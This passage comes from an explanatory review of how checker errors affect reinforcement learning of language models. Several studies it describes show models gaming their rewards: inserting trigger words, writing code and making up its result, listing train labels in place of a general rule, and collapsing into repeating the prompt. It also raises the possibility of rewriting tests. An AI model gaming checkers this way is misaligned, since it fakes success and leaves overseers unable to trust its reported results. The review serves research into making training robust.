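| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow the order the theory predicts. The model improved whenever J was clearly positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative. Even a checker that rejected 70% of correct answers was useful.

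The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine how well training works. Rad and colleagues see the difference as support for their theory, which predicts different long-run learning speeds for checkers with and without false negatives. But the theory predicts faster learning without false negatives, and in the test the checker without them did worse. The standard deviation, s, probably explains this. When few answers are right, a checker that makes only false negatives gives rewards that are nearly all 0, so s is small and the few accepted answers get large advantages. If every problem had a success rate of 12.8%, the average difference in advantage in groups of eight would be about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60 with only false positives. Once the model gets more than half of its answers right, the difference is larger with only false positives, and this is the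 situation that the long-run prediction describes.

Rad and colleagues also argue that random errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy, as long as J is positive. At a J of 0.5, training would take roughly twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy. Their test can't confirm this because it stopped while the runs with errors were still behind. By their analysis, the claim would also fail with a KL penalty, because a weaker signal balances the penalty at a lower accuracy, however long training lasts.

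The collapse at J = −0.1 was also larger than expected from J alone. The signal was a tenth as strong as the perfect checker's and in the opposite direction, yet the model lost 12.6 points with it and gained only 8 with the perfect checker. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model's answers grew longer and ran past the length limit, where they automatically got a reward of 0. Some of those answers may have been correct if finished, and giving them 0 would have lowered J further.

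Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that flipped the verdicts for a fixed share of the questions. With 40% flipped (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped (J = 0.4), although that error rate should only have slowed its training.

An error in an answer key affects every rollout for the same question, so it is not random in this sense. Such errors are especially harmful when the key contains a mistake the model tends to make, because the model is then rewarded for repeating it. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower with 10% of the keys replaced and 9.8 points lower with all of them replaced. However, 16.4% of the supposedly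 wrong answers turned out to be right, so even the full replacement did not make every key wrong.

### Words that earn a reward

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied checker errors that depend on what the model writes. The model had to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always check the answer correctly. The researchers then built one error at a time into the checker. One version accepted any output containing the word "python", even if the answer was wrong.

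They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with four rollouts per question. The percentages of right answers on the first attempt were:

| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2 | 93.0 |
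| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most a few points, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its right answers. False negatives that depended on formatting did almost no harm, because the models stopped using the bracket that triggered them. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. False negatives can still block learning if the model has no way to avoid them, for instance if the checker rejects every answer on a certain topic.

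The two trigger words had very different effects because each came with a different way of answering. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every output contained the word, nearly every output passed, so the advantages were close to zero and accuracy levelled off. With "python", the model wrote code and then made up the result of running it. For the sum above, one published output gives −33.05 instead of 79.637. Training reinforced this whole way of answering, including the made-up result, and the model lost its earlier ability to do the arithmetic.

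Measuring J before training would not have revealed the danger. Few outputs contained "python" at first, so the checker had a very low false-positive rate and a J close to 1. As the model learned to include "python", the false-positive rate rose towards 1 and J fell towards 0. J depends on the model's current outputs as well as the checker, so it can change during training even if the checker stays the same.

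### When a trigger takes over

To find out which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They describe each phrase by how often it appeared before training and by what they call its conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that outputs with the phrase would get from a perfect checker, so it is positive if those outputs tend to be right more often than others. Four of the results for OLMo were:

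| Trigger phrase | Outputs containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt over and over without answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rarer. The model stopped using it and learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect checker.

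The trigger's frequency probably matters because the trigger competes with right answers, which also earn a reward of 1. If the trigger is common, training strengthens it early, before the model has learned much arithmetic. If it is rare, right answers can become common first. Almost every rollout then earns 1, so the trigger no longer offers an advantage. Training also reinforces a phrase that usually accompanies right answers, so such a phrase spreads even from a low starting point. A trigger that the model never writes can't spread. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, and the faulty checker did it no harm.

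The outcome also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" got a wrong answer accepted only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally. The reason becomes clear from the average rewards. Suppose every output with the trigger is wrong. Its average reward is then the probability that the trigger works, while an output without the trigger earns, on average, the model's accuracy. The differences are:

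| Accuracy without the trigger | Trigger always works | Works 80% of the time | Works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| 60% | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 90% | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

A trigger that works half the time stops paying once the model gets more than half of the sums right, so training starts to discourage it. A trigger that always works pays for as long as the model makes any mistakes. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy first fell and then began to recover after about 100 steps. Right answers could make a comeback because they still earned 1, compared with an average of 0.8 for wrong answers with the trigger. (Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses only true verdicts, so it doesn't depend on how often the trigger works.)

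Some triggers are too difficult for the model to hit reliably. When the checker accepted any output whose length was within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. The exception was a range around 300 tokens, which was already about the length of the model's answers.

The tolerance results are relevant to LADDER's integrals and to the physics checkers. With a tolerance of 10%, the models learned to get close enough, and by about step 50 nearly every output passed. A checker that allowed answers to be too high but not too low led to worse results than one that allowed both, even though it accepted fewer wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided tolerance teaches the model to overestimate. An instruction-tuned model that was already good at approximate answers got worse during training with every tolerance they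 tried except the smallest, 0.01%. A physics checker needs some tolerance, but these results suggest setting it close to the actual numerical error.

### Faults that nobody planted

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers deliberately, and some are quite artificial, but checkers with natural faults have led to similar collapses. In one case that Gupta and Joshi report, the checker was a language model, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another case, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model had learned to submit empty answers.

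Models do not learn to exploit many of the false positives that occur naturally. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs through. Over 800 training steps, the false positives did not increase in any of three model families. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. Each weak test suite misses different bugs, so no single trick works across many problems, as "python" did. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in a limited set of tasks that inspecting the tests could have identified in advance.

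### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model learning to exploit an incomplete check. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model must find the rule behind the labels and write it in a logic language. In a very small problem, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

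The checker applies the model's answer to the trains and tests whether every label comes out right. It does this correctly, but it also accepts an answer that just states "train0 is eastbound". Such an answer contains no rule, so it can't be used to label any other train. It passes the test without doing the task, as did answers in LADDER that left the integral unsolved.

Helff and colleagues detect such answers by renaming the objects. They change train0 to "t1" and its car to "c1", keep the colours the same, and apply the same answer again. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but the statement about train0 fails because it now refers to nothing. Renaming also exposes lists that are harder to recognise. For one problem, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, that a train is eastbound if it has this car or that car, but the rule identified individual cars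 by name.

They ran this test on 1,000 problems with a range of existing models. GPT-5 listed labels on four of them. GPT-5 nano, a smaller version, listed labels on 368, including 184 of the 250 hardest. GPT-5 mini listed them on none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Over 90% of the lists came from the harder half of the problems. This fits the comparison of rewards above, because listing labels increases reward most on problems where the model would otherwise rarely earn any.

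Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with checkers list labels, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never did. This evidence is suggestive at best. OpenAI does not publish how it trained its models, so which of them were trained with checkers is partly a guess. Two Olmo 3 models that certainly had such training also never listed labels, though a later version with more reinforcement learning, Olmo 3.1, listed them on 13 problems.

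Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B with identical settings except for the checker. One copy was rewarded using the original labels and the other using the renamed problem. In the run with the original checker, the reward and the score on renamed problems rose together until about step 250, after which the reward kept climbing but the score levelled off. By step 500 the gap between them was about 3.5 points, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the run with renamed problems, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

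The renamed check removes this shortcut, but a model could still pass without finding a general rule. It could describe each eastbound train separately by its features, for example "it has a red car and a short blue car, or a long green car and no roof". Such an answer still passes after renaming because the colours and shapes stay the same. Testing the answer on new trains that follow the same rule would usually catch it.

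### Random rewards that raised scores

Training can raise a model's score even when J is zero, meaning that the reward contains no information about which answers are right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from random rewards.

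*Spurious Rewards* argues that GRPO's limit on updates favours whatever the model already tends to do. An update can typically raise a token's probability by at most 20% of its current value, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason in code without running it, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90% during training. The same habit ruined the models in the "python" experiment, so its value evidently depends on how well the model can work out the result of the code.

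Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. The limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens when they trained the same model, and scores often rose when they removed it.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* provides evidence that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model did this for any problem in a newer set. Random rewards might therefore help Qwen recall memorized answers. When the researchers trained it on newly generated arithmetic, correct rewards produced steady gains, unlike random ones.

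*A strong starting model.* Chen and colleagues propose that a model with mostly right answers suffers less from random rewards because it produces fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce. They calculate how much advantage the right answers lose compared with a perfect checker, which averages c(8 − c)/8 for c right answers in a group of eight. But this formula gives the same loss, 1.5, for six right answers as for two, and a smaller loss wouldn't show that the model improves. Their experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps with random rewards, before training became unstable. The effect is therefore not unique to Qwen. Memorization could still explain it, since Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having seen MATH-500.

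*Skills the model has but rarely uses.* Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used synthetic problems that could not have leaked into the training data. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general pretraining and one from shortly after it had begun to train on more selected data. Both learned from exactly the same outputs with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination:

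| Source of the outputs | Version being trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical data, so the difference must come from the model. In another experiment, the questions consisted of random tokens. One run raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5% when the tokens followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no run got above 23% without that instruction. This suggests training can bring out a skill the model already has, even when neither the questions nor the rewards contain anything to learn.

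The best runs make random rewards look more useful than they are. On average, the later version gained only 4.5 points from the earlier version's outputs, and picking out the run that reached 80% would have required checking answers. Part of the average gain may also come from the low starting score. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain far more, so random changes can raise the average even if they are as likely to hurt as to help.

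According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen's gain on MATH-500 largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, so memorization probably accounts for much of it. Memorization can't explain the results on synthetic problems. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a simpler objection to many such results, that a trained model should at least beat its untrained version with a better prompt.

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so the dispute affects how to read the rest of the evidence. If Qwen improved on an old mathematics test despite a faulty checker, the improvement may be weak evidence about the checker. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing against a run with random rewards, using other model families, and testing on problems newer than the model.

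### What each repair can fix

If errors are random and their rates are known, simple arithmetic can undo their average effect. One replaces each reward r with

(r − f) / J

In the earlier example, with f = 0.2 and J = 0.7, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. The average reward, taken over the checker's errors, is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for a right answer and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 for a wrong one, as with a perfect checker. Individual rewards become more extreme as J shrinks, which makes the updates noisier. The correction has to come after GRPO's scaling, which would otherwise cancel it.

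A related method needs only the false-negative rate, which a small second checker can estimate from about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the checker rejected answers because of their format. With ordinary checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even when it was given the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against errors that the model can exploit. Both would probably fail there too because, as Xin notes, they use only error rates, while the damage from systematic errors depends on their pattern.

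A more accurate checker improves training less than its accuracy would suggest. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a small language model gave a second opinion whenever a rule-based checker rejected an answer. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer, but the study did not report how many wrong answers the second model accepted. Another language-model checker was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed set of answers but added only 0.8 points when used as the reward. Using a language model instead of rules can even make training worse, by replacing harmless false negatives with false positives that the model being trained can trigger.

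Training a checker to resist known tricks partly works. In one experiment, it reduced the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all the collapses they had caused. But a new search still found words that got 9% to 31% of wrong answers past the improved checkers.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for such faults before training by giving a checker many altered outputs and seeing which ones it wrongly accepts. This takes less compute than retraining a model. However, it doesn't show which faults a particular model would learn to exploit, and it covers only the kinds of alteration its users think of.

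Repairing the data has worked best for errors in the data. Rechecking the answer keys was the only remedy that helped against wrong keys. For the programming tests that let bugs through, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. Neither repair helps with a fault in the checker itself, such as a trigger word. If the model can change the checker's files, it may learn to rewrite the tests instead of solving the problem, so the checker has to run where the model cannot reach it.

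The most general remedy researchers have tried is to use a trusted checker occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse with "python" required it on every second step. In most cases the model kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers, so that it passed both checkers. Every output then earned the same reward on the steps with the faulty checker, so the model learned nothing from those steps and nearly all the learning came from the trusted checker. A developer who can use a trusted checker that often might do better to use it on every step and train for fewer steps.
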